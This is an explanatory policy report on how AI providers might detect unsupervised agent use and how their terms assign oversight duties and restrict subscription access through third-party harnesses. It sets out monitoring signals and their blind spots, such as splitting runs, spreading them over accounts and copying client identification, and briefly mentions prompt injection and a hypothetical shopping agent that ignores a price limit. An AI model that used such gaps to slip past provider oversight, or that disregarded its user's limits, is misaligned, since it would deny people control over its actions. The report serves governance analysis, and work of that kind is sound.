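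The provider can also read the list of tools in every request, but one general tool can replace many specific ones. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that over 45% of coding agents' tool calls were shell commands, typed instructions that can do almost anything the user can do on the computer. A harness could also leave the list empty and carry out commands that the model writes as ordinary text. The tools also indicate what an agent can do, not how closely someone supervises it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that has a lot of autonomy because it runs all day in the background, but can use only a calculator.

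Client software usually identifies itself in its requests, and providers already check this identification when they enforce subscription rules. But another program can copy the identification, and a genuine client may offer both supervised and unsupervised modes. If the provider runs the harness itself, however, it can record the mode directly.

Some websites face a related problem because they want to admit agents but keep out simple scripts. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test in which the website generates a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of 800 questions correctly, while two rule-based scripts scored 21% and 4%. A correct answer is evidence that a language model is taking part, but not that a person is supervising it, because an agent can pass just as easily without supervision. The test would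 also be of little use to the model's provider, which already knows that its model is taking part.

### Triggers that depend on how the work runs

Run length looks promising as a signal of autonomous use because most turns are very short. In Anthropic's data on interactive Claude Code sessions, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 and then fell somewhat. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish their logs. Their Claude Code turns had a median of about 20 seconds and a 99.9th percentile of 55 minutes. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption. A one-hour limit would leave nearly all ordinary turns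 unaffected and catch most overnight runs.

However, these measurements mostly cover people at a keyboard. Anthropic looked only at interactive sessions, Baumann and colleagues removed data that seemed to come from bots, and Johnston and colleagues excluded turns started by batch scripts when measuring running times. The figures may therefore greatly understate how common unattended work is.

Run length also depends on engineering choices unrelated to supervision. Anthropic notes that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner, and that subagents shorten a turn by working simultaneously. A faster version of the same model could bring a job under the limit, as could a scheduler that divides a night's work into short runs. The software engineer Osmani lists schedules, loops and background sessions among the features of current coding agents in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. A provider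 may not even know which API requests belong to the same run.

The number of agents a user runs in parallel can help a provider estimate how much attention each one can get. Johnston and colleagues counted Codex agents as concurrent if their turns overlapped in separate threads for at least 30 seconds. During one week in June 2026, about 64% of individual users and 67% of users with business accounts never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's own staff, only about 11% kept to one at a time, and nearly 29% ran five or more at some point. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day. That could mean three agents working around the clock or five working through a 14-hour day, so even a total this high doesn't show that any agent ran while the employee slept.

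Smaller numbers of simultaneous runs are harder to interpret. Five runs on one API key may belong to five developers, each supervising one, and a deployer can spread 50 runs over several accounts. Counting every subagent as a separate run would also flag a lot of ordinary coding as autonomous use, since Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code delegated at least one task to a subagent in 48% of sessions.

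The share of actions that a person approves seems closest to what the tier is meant to distinguish, but people can approve actions without considering them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve individual commands by reflex. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed.

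The approval share can also drop suddenly when a default setting changes. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to make "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode an automated classifier checks each action, and a person normally sees a prompt only after repeated blocks. Under a rule based on human approval, this change would have moved many customers into the agent tier.

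Counting approvals misses some of the ways people supervise agents. In the Claude Code sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users interrupted about 4.5% of turns, but they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46%. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude asked questions more often than people interrupted it, so these rates seem to vary with the users and the software version. Anthropic recommends against requiring approval of every action and would instead ask whether a person is in a position to monitor and intervene. The company benefits when its agents are interrupted less, but the independent data support its view that people also supervise in ways other than approving each action.

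Correcting an action afterwards works for a draft but not for a payment that nobody can reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which depends on the system's design, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. A deployer might approve 99 harmless edits and let the hundredth action, a payment, go through unseen, and the approval share would still be 99%.

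### Four workloads under three triggers

Suppose a provider has four customers, with invented figures:

- A student asks a chatbot a question, and it runs one web search without asking permission.
- A developer spends two hours on one coding task and approves all 60 edits. The agent also reads 40 files without asking.
- Another developer leaves an agent to repair an export function for eight hours, with no approvals.
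- A shop runs a customer service in which a coordinating agent passes enquiries to specialist agents. They look up orders and issue refunds in about two minutes, and no employee checks them.

| Workload | Any tool is enabled | The run lasts over an hour | A person approves under half of tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with one search | Agent tier | Ordinary access | Agent tier |
| Coding with every edit approved | Agent tier | Agent tier | Ordinary access |
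| Unattended overnight run | Agent tier | Agent tier | Agent tier |
| Customer service with many agents | Agent tier | Ordinary access | Agent tier |

The triggers agree only on the overnight run. A rule based on tools puts everyone in the agent tier, including the student. A rule based on run length puts the developer who is sitting at the screen in that tier but misses the refunds that nobody checks. The approval rule handles those two cases correctly but treats a web search as unsupervised work. Its result also depends on how many files an agent reads. If the coding agent had read 61 files instead of 40, the developer would have approved 60 of 121 calls, just under half, and would have been put in the agent tier for the same edits.

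The provider could count only actions that change something outside the conversation, such as edits, refunds and messages. The student would then leave the agent tier, and the developer would stay out of it however many files the agent read. The tier would correctly include only the overnight run and the customer service. But to apply this rule through an API, the provider would need to know what each tool does and whether a person approved its use, and the provider's records often show neither.

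The five levels don't resolve the customer service case either. The shopper who types the enquiry is the agent's user, and may answer its questions and confirm the refund. That could place the agent at level 3 or 4, even though nobody at the shop is watching it. If a tier holds the deployer responsible, the provider should therefore ask whether the deployer supervises the agent.

It is probably most practical for deployers to declare unsupervised use and for the provider to use the other signals to decide which declarations to question. The shop could describe its service accurately in a sentence. If it claimed that employees checked every refund, but the provider saw hundreds of simultaneous two-minute runs, the provider would have good reason to question the claim.

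## What providers' terms require of people who run agents

If the shop in that example declared that nobody checks its agent's refunds, little would change under today's contracts. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (maker of the Grok models) hold the deployer responsible for what an agent does. They add stricter conditions for certain actions and fields of work, but rarely ask whether anyone supervises the agent. The main exception is a set of rules Anthropic introduced in November 2026 for machines that act on a model's output without human approval.

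### OpenAI's rules on oversight and high-stakes actions

Two OpenAI documents apply most directly to agents. The *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain rules for particular products and take precedence over a customer's main agreement if the two conflict. The Usage Policies, in force since 20 November, apply to all OpenAI services.

Section 14 of the Service terms covers "dots and related agentic features", which can take actions, share content and pay for things on a user's behalf. The user decides what access, authority and instructions to give them, and is responsible for what they do. The user must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". That includes giving clear instructions, setting suitable limits and reviewing the agent's actions and messages.

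Lawyers would call this a standard, as opposed to a fixed rule such as "stop after 300 tool calls". A standard adapts to the task. Someone who has an agent sort holiday photographs overnight can reasonably check the result in the morning, but should probably read an agent's messages to customers before they go out. OpenAI also avoids having to decide which runs count as unsupervised. But users can't be sure in advance that they have done enough. Section 14 doesn't specify whether the review must come before the action, and it requires no log, time limit or emergency contact.

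Section 14 may also not cover many agents. It concerns OpenAI's own features, and a developer who writes a harness and connects it to the API may not be using one. The API section requires such customers to follow OpenAI's documentation and ensure their users do too, but it doesn't mention oversight. The Codex section only warns that generated code may be subject to other people's licences. If Codex doesn't count as a "related agentic feature", section 14 places no duty of oversight on the developer who leaves it to repair an export function overnight.

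OpenAI's Usage Policies fill part of this gap, because they apply however a customer reaches the model. They ban the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". High-stakes actions include decisions, transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. Sensitive areas include critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, safety components of products, national security and policing, and migration. The *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes the change to this requirement as a clarification.

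The mention of transactions and submissions is relevant to agents, which can file an eviction claim as well as recommend one. But OpenAI doesn't define "human review", so a housing officer who clicks "approve" on 200 refusals in ten minutes has arguably reviewed them. Such quick approvals may well be common, since many Claude Code users seem to approve permission prompts by reflex. For tools that give other people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, OpenAI is more specific and requires a licensed professional to be appropriately involved.

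Neither document contains a general duty to tell people that they are dealing with an agent. The Usage Policies ban deceit and impersonation, and users may not imply that the AI holds professional credentials. Customers who create synthetic voices with the Prompt-to-Voice feature must disclose that the speech is AI-generated. A deployer would therefore have to tell people if its agent phoned them with such a voice, but might not have to if the agent emailed them and never claimed to be human.

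### Anthropic's general rules for agents

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. It applies to anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including through a cloud platform or someone else's product, so a company that runs its agent on Claude in Microsoft's Foundry must comply with it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the policy part of individual subscribers' contracts. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, with new examples that reflect the longer and more independent work Claude now does.

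Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies the same rules to agents as to every other use. It makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy comply, including when an agent acts through tools, browsers or connected systems. The earlier wording, which ConductAtlas' *Agentic AI Minimal Footprint and Human Oversight Requirements* quotes, only required compliance and referred readers to a list of examples. The new wording makes it harder for a deployer to argue that the agent broke the rules by itself.

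ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, says the older clause requires keeping people in control and giving agents a minimal footprint, which would normally mean no more access than the task needs. The clause it quotes requires neither, and the current policy has no general minimal-footprint rule. A deployer who relied on the summary would think Anthropic requires a supervisor for every agent, when it requires human review or control only for certain high-risk uses.

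Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, a help article that predates the November policy, lists agent uses that the general rules forbid. Deployers may not use agents to flood a server with traffic, coordinate harassment, manipulate online polls, report people in bulk through abuse forms or create accounts to escape detection. Without authorisation, they may not use agents to make financial transactions or to enter another person's account with that person's stored credentials.

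Nearly all of these acts would be just as objectionable if a person did them by hand. The list is less useful for accidents, such as when the price-checking agent overwhelms someone else's service. The effect is much the same as that of a banned attack, but the deployer only wanted to know the prices. Anthropic's example concerns flooding servers "to disrupt services", so it is unclear whether an unintended overload breaks the rule.

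Anthropic has a clearer disclosure rule than OpenAI. Anyone who offers a consumer-facing chatbot or agent that communicates directly with external users must tell them that they are dealing with AI, at least at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. The disclosure need not name Claude. The rule works well for a shop's customer service agent but less well for an agent that emails a stranger to ask for a quotation, because the stranger sees no interface and may not count as a "user". Even then, Anthropic bans bots that claim to be human, so the deployer could not have the agent deny being AI.

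Between them, the two companies' policies also restrict resale, unsolicited safety testing, routing requests through consumer subscriptions and using outputs to train other models.

### Decisions about people

Anthropic sets extra requirements when a model recommends what an individual should do, or what should happen to them, in one of 11 areas. These are law, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication. A qualified person must meaningfully review the recommendation before anyone passes it on as advice or uses it to carry out a decision. A reviewer is qualified if they have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field, and a licence where the law requires one. They must also have the authority to change the recommendation, and they remain responsible for the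 result. The individual must be told clearly that AI was involved.

Anthropic's rule is more precise than OpenAI's about who reviews and when. If an agent redraws a warehouse's shifts every night, a manager with suitable experience has to review each new rota before it takes effect, because setting shifts falls under employment. The workers also have to know that AI helped produce it. The agent can still draft the rota unattended overnight. Anthropic sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't ask for a record of it, so how carefully the manager must read the rota is a matter of judgement.

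Several exclusions keep the requirement from spreading to everything near a sensitive field:

- General information is exempt, such as an explanation of how a treatment works that nobody has applied to a particular patient.
- Internal drafts, research and summaries are exempt if they are not the recommendation itself.
- An agent may explain advice or a decision that a qualified person has already given.
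- It may carry out a decision that a person has already made, or apply a fixed formula that leaves no judgement to the model.

The warehouse agent could therefore send out the approved rota without further review.

Another exemption covers some decisions that are wholly in the individual's favour. Where the law permits, no human has to review an agent's decision to pay an insurance claim, approve care that a clinician has ordered, or grant a healthcare service or public benefit. A reduced payment or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify. An insurer could let an agent approve straightforward claims overnight and leave the doubtful ones for its staff. The exemption protects claimants, not the insurer, which could lose a lot of money if the agent paid false claims. However, the insurer has a strong incentive to guard against that itself, while claimants have no control over the agent.

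The requirement now covers more of what companies do internally. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) had limited the high-risk rules to outputs that reach consumers, excluding dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make a high-risk recommendation, so they cover a company that ranks job applicants with an internal tool, even if it never shares the ranking. The rules have also become looser in one respect. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that the previous policy treated automatically generated content for publication as high-risk, and the new list omits it. An agent that writes and publishes articles by itself no longer needs a reviewer on that ground.

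### Control of machines

The rules on physical actions are new. They apply when hardware acts on Claude's output without human approval and can do any of the following:

- move through space that people share
- apply enough force to injure someone
- control hazardous energy or materials
- act on the human body
- control safety systems such as fire suppression
- run an industrial process in which a fault could injure people

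Of the providers' conditions compared here, this one is the closest to a tier for autonomous use, because its requirements apply only when no qualified person reviews the commands before the machine carries them out.

A deployer who does come under them needs a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. The equipment itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, must enforce any limits on things like speed, force, temperature and dose.

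Suppose Claude steers a delivery robot around a hospital. An employee watches the robot and can press a stop button. A separate controller limits it to 5 km/h, even if Claude sends a command for 20. The robot halts if it loses its network connection, so Anthropic can also suspend the hospital's account without leaving a moving machine out of control. With software agents, cutting off the model can do damage by leaving a task half finished.

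Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits, provided the worst possible outcome is discomfort or inconvenience. It also exempts equipment the model only monitors, and automated laboratory work with harmless materials inside enclosed instruments. Before connecting a model to any hardware, users should consider what could go wrong, whom it could affect, and how much control they keep compared with the model's autonomy. They should also consider the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

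Software agents have no equivalent rule, although the same design would often suit them. A database can block deletions from an agent's account whatever commands the model sends, and a bank can reject payments above a set amount. Anthropic requires an independent limit for a robot arm that could bruise someone but not for an agent that could erase a hospital's appointment system. Bodily injury is a good reason to start with machines, and software is harder to divide into six categories. But erasing hospital appointments can also injure people, and software controls are cheaper to build.

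### Five providers' terms compared

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek as they stood in November 2025. The researchers started with Anthropic's terms because they were the most comprehensive, and looked for equivalents of each clause in the other four companies' terms. They added clauses that Anthropic lacked and grouped the results into 15 broad categories, such as child safety, fraud and high-risk uses.

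Anthropic had terms in all 15 categories, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in eight and xAI in seven. Anthropic and OpenAI rank highest partly because the researchers took the categories from those two companies' terms. A vague sentence also counts as much as a page of detail. Google covered many categories with only a few specific clauses, spread over several documents that Davidson and colleagues found hard to navigate.

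None of the 15 categories was about agents. The closest was high-risk uses, for which every provider except DeepSeek had special requirements, though DeepSeek's terms did prohibit giving professional advice without appropriate professional input and passing a chatbot off as a human. Overall, Davidson and colleagues saw companies moving accountability from themselves to their users.

Loyal Agents, a project that wants companies offering agents to accept duties of loyalty and care, reached a similar conclusion in April 2026 about the consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Under all four products' terms, users bore the risk of relying on the output and of their own actions, and paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google limited its liability to $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater, and xAI limited its liability to $100 or the fees paid. Loyal Agents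 notes that a company building an agent on one of these models can promise its own customers more. A travel agency could refund bookings that its AI agent gets wrong, even though the model's provider would not refund the agency.

Google has since gone furthest in treating agents as a separate product category. Its terms for Antigravity, its software for coding with agents, define AI agents as goal-oriented systems that act for the user "in a supervised or autonomous manner". The user is solely responsible for the agents' actions, for deciding whether they suit the task, for their access to data and systems, and for supervising them in production environments, where mistakes can affect real customers. A December 2025 version of the terms for Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise gave business users similar responsibilities.

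Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* classify Co-Scientist, a multi-agent research tool, as an "AI Agent" and apply the company's agent terms to it. ConductAtlas reports that in October 2026 Google Cloud extended its general restrictions to such agents, including those on high-risk activities and unapproved cryptocurrency mining.

Under this approach, Google does not need to detect autonomous use, because it knows which of its products are agents. But the Antigravity definition covers both supervised and autonomous agents, so a developer who approves every edit has the same contract as one who leaves the agent unattended. Agents that customers build on the plain Gemini API are covered by other documents, including Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March. Developers may not use that API in services that people under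 18 are likely to access, which would rule out a homework agent for schoolchildren. According to ConductAtlas, Google requires human supervision of automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas like employment, healthcare and finance.

As written, the consumer terms that xAI issued on 10 April 2026 go further. According to Loyal Agents, they prohibit high-stakes automated decisions that affect safety, legal or material rights, or well-being. They also prohibit "taking unauthorized actions on behalf of others", which readily applies to agents.

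| Provider | Terms specific to agents | Human review | Disclosure of AI | Who is responsible | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Section 14, for its own agentic features | Required for high-stakes actions; section 14 also requires oversight suited to the task | Required for Prompt-to-Voice speech; deceit and impersonation banned | User | User needs permission to use the card, must monitor accounts and report errors |
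| Anthropic | A clause applying the general rules to agents; controls on physical actions | By a qualified person in 11 areas, with exclusions | Required for consumer-facing agents and for high-risk advice and decisions | User | Unauthorised and fraudulent transactions banned |
| Google | Separate agent terms in several products | Supervision required for consequential automated decisions | Users may not claim that a person made AI-generated content | User, "solely" in the agent terms | Part of the user's responsibility for agents' actions |
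| xAI (consumer terms) | Ban on unauthorised actions on behalf of others | High-stakes automated decisions banned | General ban on fraud | User | Part of the ban on unauthorised actions |
| DeepSeek (November 2025) | Not a category in the study | No high-stakes rule; professional advice needs professional input | Users may not pass a chatbot off as human | Not a category in the study | Not a category in the study |

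The review rules mostly depend on the consequences of an action. This is sensible for decisions about people, since a careless loan refusal does the same harm whether it came from an agent or from a clerk using a chatbot. But it leaves a gap when a long unsupervised run does damage in an ordinary field such as shopping, office work or programming. Differences between providers' terms also weaken the stricter ones, because a deployer who finds Anthropic's review requirement too slow can often switch the agent to another provider's model, although the law on lending or employment still applies.

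### An agent that buys the wrong goods

A man asks an agent to buy two ink cartridges and lets it use a debit card saved in his browser. Overnight, it orders a $240 multipack that doesn't fit his printer.

Suppose first that he used an OpenAI feature covered by section 14. He is responsible for transactions made on his behalf. He needed permission to use the card, and he had it because the card was his. He also had to give "appropriate purchase guidance". He named the item but gave no printer model or maximum price, so he may not have met this requirement. He must monitor his account and promptly report the mistake to his bank or payment provider. If he had paid with ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service, the wallet's own terms would apply too. The high-stakes rule probably doesn't help him because, although a purchase is a transaction, few people would consider buying ink a sensitive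 area.

If he had specified the printer model and a limit of $60, and the agent had ignored both, he would have a good case that he had guided it properly. Section 14 would still make him responsible for the transaction, because the duty to guide the agent is separate from the responsibility for its purchases. A deployer can therefore have to pay for a fault in the model that his instructions didn't prevent.

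If the man runs the agent on Claude in his own harness, Anthropic's Usage Policy makes him responsible for keeping it within the rules. Buying the wrong ink doesn't break those rules. The finance category covers investment and tax advice, so the order doesn't need review by a qualified person. The policy has no equivalent of OpenAI's duties to guide purchases and monitor accounts, and no rule on who bears the cost of an honest mistake. The man has still paid $240, and the policy doesn't entitle him to recover it from Anthropic.

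The two sets of terms agree more closely if the saved card belongs to his flatmate, who never approved the purchase. He has then broken both OpenAI's rule on permission and the ban on unauthorised transactions in Anthropic's help article. If the agent entered the flatmate's account to reach the card, he has also broken the article's ban on unauthorised use of stored credentials. Either company could restrict his access, but that wouldn't return the flatmate's money.

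The shop may offer the most useful remedy. SlashGear reports that Target, an American retailer, treats what an agent does for a customer as the customer's own act. Target also told Business Insider that customers would still be able to return or exchange purchases once it had integrated its shop with Google's Gemini. If the man bought the ink there, he could return it under the ordinary policy, whichever model had chosen it.

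### What a contract can and cannot do

After the cheesecake shopper bought a plane ticket, each party could blame the others. Contracts settle some questions of responsibility in advance. Between OpenAI and the man who wanted ink, for example, the man is responsible. Contracts also give the provider grounds to act. Anthropic's previous policy let the company restrict or end access if it learned of a violation. Rijo notes that suspicion is now enough, and that the possible responses include a warning. With agents, this lets the provider act on incomplete records, but a customer can also lose access over something the agent never did.

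A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. OpenAI can require API customers to make sure that their own users follow its documentation, which extends the conditions to those users. The flatmate, the shop and the stranger who receives an agent's emails aren't part of these agreements, so OpenAI's terms can't take away any legal claim they have against the man or OpenAI. The terms also don't normally let the flatmate insist on the oversight that the man promised to provide.

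The terms also don't prevent the behaviour they forbid. Davidson and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve agents. Grok users were making sexualised images of women and children without consent, and xAI said it would suspend people who did so. The researchers cite a count of at least 20,000 images since 25 December 2025, which was still rising when they wrote in January. They also note that people tend not to read terms.

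Accidents are even harder to deter, since the deployer of a faulty shopping agent already wants it to buy the right thing. A card with a $60 limit would have blocked the $240 order whether or not the man had read section 14. Anthropic's rules for machines require this kind of technical limit. For software, OpenAI asks for "appropriate limits" on its own agentic features and lets the user choose them, while Anthropic's agent clause doesn't mention limits. Neither company's usage rules require the deployer of an ordinary software agent to keep logs, name someone who can stop it at night or report an accident. The deployer, who is responsible for the damage, may therefore have no record of how it happened.

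## Subscriptions, API keys and third-party agent software

The man whose agent bought the wrong ink could pay for its model through a subscription, which gives a usage allowance for a flat monthly price, or use an API key and pay for each request. A subscription is usually much cheaper for heavy use, so many people connected theirs to agents written by other developers. Anthropic restricted this in 2026, Google banned it and later allowed part of it, and OpenAI offered it as a feature. Their rules already treat some agents differently from other use, based on which software sends the request rather than whether anyone supervises the agent.

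### Login tokens and API keys

Claude Code signs subscribers in through OAuth, a common standard that lets a program use an account without its password. The program opens a web page where the subscriber approves the connection, then receives a code and exchanges it for an access token and a refresh token. According to *Appendix G*, part of an online guide to Claude Code's source code, the program then sends the access token directly to Anthropic's API and needs no API key. When the access token expires, the program uses the refresh token to get a new one.

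An API key is simpler. The customer creates it once in a developer account and copies it into any program that needs it.

A subscription and an API key can give access to the same model, but under different billing and contracts. Grida's *ChatGPT Subscription Native Provider Specification*, which describes how one outside program connects to ChatGPT plans, notes that signing in to Codex uses the customer's plan, while using an API key falls under OpenAI's platform billing and policies. Anthropic's Commercial Terms govern API keys, and its Consumer Terms govern individual subscriptions. The Consumer Terms of October 2025 ban access by bots and scripts, except with an API key or where Anthropic explicitly permits it.

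An access token is a string of characters, so another program can copy it and attach it to its own requests. The provider then receives a valid token from a paying subscriber and has to work out from other details that the request didn't come from the provider's own harness.

### Why a continuously running agent upsets a flat price

A flat price relies on most customers using much less than their allowance. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month, or $2,000 in total. If 95 of them cost the provider $10 each and the other five run agents that cost it $150 each, the provider spends $1,700 and makes a profit. If ten subscribers run such agents, it spends $2,400 and makes a loss.

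Usage limits cap the loss on each account but don't remove the problem. Anthropic's Pro plan has one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets every week. The Max plan has five times those limits. The Ultra plan has ten times Pro's weekly limit and, for verified accounts, no five-hour limit. A person might use up one or two five-hour allowances in a working day, but an agent can start again at every reset until it reaches the weekly limit. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* states that the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage". If most subscribers reached them every week, Anthropic would have to lower the limits or raise the price.

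Computing capacity is also limited. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that Anthropic had tightened session limits at peak times before it acted against outside agents, and that heavy agent use can make the service less available to other users.

### What one unattended agent costs

An agent's bill grows quickly because each request repeats the history. Providers charge by the text token, a short piece of text that has nothing to do with a login token. Suppose the overnight repair takes 100 requests. The first contains 20,000 text tokens, and the history then grows by 1,000 with each request, half of it written by the model and half returned by tools. For n requests that start at S text tokens and grow by d each time:

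total input = nS + dn(n − 1)/2

In this example, the run uses 6.95 million text tokens of input, although the model writes only 50,000 tokens. At hypothetical prices of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the run costs $36.

Caching greatly reduces this cost. The provider keeps the part of the request it has already processed and charges less when the next request repeats it. Only 119,000 of the input tokens are new. If the repeated ones cost a tenth of the normal price, the run costs $5.26, and $3.42 of that is still for repeated input.

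| Pattern of use | Runs in 30 days | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | $36 | $5.26 |
| One run every night | 30 | $1,080 | $158 |
| One run every hour, day and night | 720 | $25,920 | $3,788 |

According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month. That would pay for fewer than four of these runs through an API. Someone who could fit a nightly run into a $20 plan would save about $138 a month.

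The cost depends heavily on how the agent works. A run of 200 requests would cost about $15.40, nearly three times as much as a run of 100. Either run would cost less with a harness that shortens the history, as Codex does. Anthropic's listed cache prices cover five minutes of storage, so if an agent waits longer than that for a slow test, Anthropic charges full price for its history again. Ten such pauses near the end of the 100-request run could add more than $5 and double the bill. The fast mode of Opus 5.5 also costs twice the standard price.

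API prices normally include the provider's profit, so they overstate what the agent costs the provider, but they do show what a subscriber gains. Zed (2026), a company that makes a code editor, estimated in May that Claude subscriptions had subsidised agent use by roughly 15 to 30 times relative to API prices. If a fully used $20 plan gave $300 to $600 worth of API use, it would have covered 57 to 114 of these runs, which is plenty for the nightly agent but far too few for the hourly one.

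### Anthropic and OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a popular open-source program for running agents continuously. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*, it appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot and was renamed twice after trademark complaints from Anthropic. On 14 February 2026, its creator, Peter Steinberger, announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over the project.

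Four days later, Anthropic published a stricter rule. Subscribers could not use their login tokens in any other product, tool or service, including Anthropic's own Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The AI Report describes this as a change to the Consumer Terms. Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained* places it in the Claude Code documentation, which is more likely because the Consumer Terms kept their October 2025 date. Some users reported losing their accounts. Anthropic replied that it had only clarified existing language and would not cancel any accounts. It also said that "nothing changes" in how customers had been using their accounts, although the documentation banned subscription logins in OpenClaw.

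In April Anthropic acted on the rule. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes an email in which Anthropic told customers that from 4 April their subscription limits would no longer cover "third-party harnesses including OpenClaw". They could still run OpenClaw on Claude with an API key or extra paid usage. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit equal to one month's subscription, which they could claim until 17 April and spend on outside products as well as Anthropic's own.

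Axios quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny on the reasons for the decision: "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools." He added that Anthropic was managing its capacity and giving priority to customers of its own products and API. Steinberger asked Anthropic to reconsider. The Next Web (2026) reported that he called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers, and that some users' costs could rise up to 50 times. A 50-fold increase would take someone on a $20 plan to $1,000 a month, enough for about six of the example runs every day.

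A broader change was due on 15 June. Zed explained that Anthropic planned to keep the existing limits for its chat and for Claude Code in a terminal. Other agent use would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20, $100 or $200, depending on the plan, at full API prices. The credit would cover third-party tools, the Agent SDK and "claude -p", a command that runs Claude Code without an interactive session.

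The same program would have cost different amounts depending on how someone started it. A developer who typed instructions to Claude Code in Zed's terminal would have used the ordinary plan, while one who gave the same instructions through Zed's agent panel would have used the credit, even if they approved every edit. The planned change roughly targeted unattended work, since scripts often use "claude -p", but it would also have applied to many supervised sessions.

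Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) records that Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due. The company said that "for now" the SDK, "claude -p" and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April email. On 7 October it added monthly API credits to some plans, worth $100 on Max, $200 on Ultra and up to $500 on Team. At the example's prices, the Max credit would pay for 19 runs. Anthropic also confirmed that the SDK and "claude -p" still use the ordinary limits when a subscriber signs in with a plan, but this time did not mention third-party apps.

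These statements leave it unclear whether a subscriber may now run OpenClaw on a Claude plan. Using an API key is the safe choice, and the new credits should cover that usage because they apply to the API in general.

The rules for companies are clearer. Under *Legal and compliance*, a business may offer Claude Code on its own platform if it leaves the program unmodified and each customer signs in and pays separately. It may not build a Claude login into its own app, collect customers' login tokens or send requests through their plans. Anthropic's November Usage Policy also bans "services that route requests through consumer subscriptions" and services that misrepresent which program is making the request. That wording fits a company reselling access better than an individual connecting an agent to a personal plan.

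### OpenAI's shared allowance

OpenAI lets subscribers use their plans in some other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT* describes two permissions. The first gives a website or app the user's name, email address and profile picture. The second lets a participating tool use the allowance in the user's plan. The user can limit how much the tool uses, and the tool doesn't get access to the user's ChatGPT conversations or memory.

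Sharing is off by default, according to OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)*, and can include credits the user has bought. The tool draws on the user's existing allowance instead of getting its own. Subscribers still may not share their login details or resell access, and OpenAI bills API use separately.

This can include another company's harness. In May, Zed announced that people could sign in with ChatGPT and run OpenAI's models through Zed's own agent, with the same usage they would get in Codex. By then Anthropic had blocked OpenClaw and was planning to charge Zed's users separately. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from its developer event on 29 September, describes an expanded "commitment to an open ecosystem". However, OpenAI launched Sign in with ChatGPT with a limited set of partners, and other developers still have to fill in a form to express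 interest.

OpenAI's method has an advantage over a copied login token because it identifies the tool being used. When someone signs in to a partner's tool, OpenAI records the application, the permissions it requested and the user's decision. If one tool caused problems, OpenAI could investigate it instead of searching through traffic that all appeared to come from OpenAI's own software. An organisation's administrators can also set permissions for individual applications, and the usage limit could stop an agent stuck in a loop. But a subscriber who shares an allowance doesn't have to say whether anyone will be watching the agent.

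### Google's Antigravity terms and the suspended account

Google used to forbid subscribers from accessing Antigravity through third-party agents. nicolasneira-com.pages.dev (2026) quotes an earlier Google FAQ that named Claude Code, OpenClaw and the coding agent OpenCode as examples of prohibited tools. Anyone who used such tools risked suspension. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *Google 強調* (2026) that heavy users did so anyway to save on API fees.

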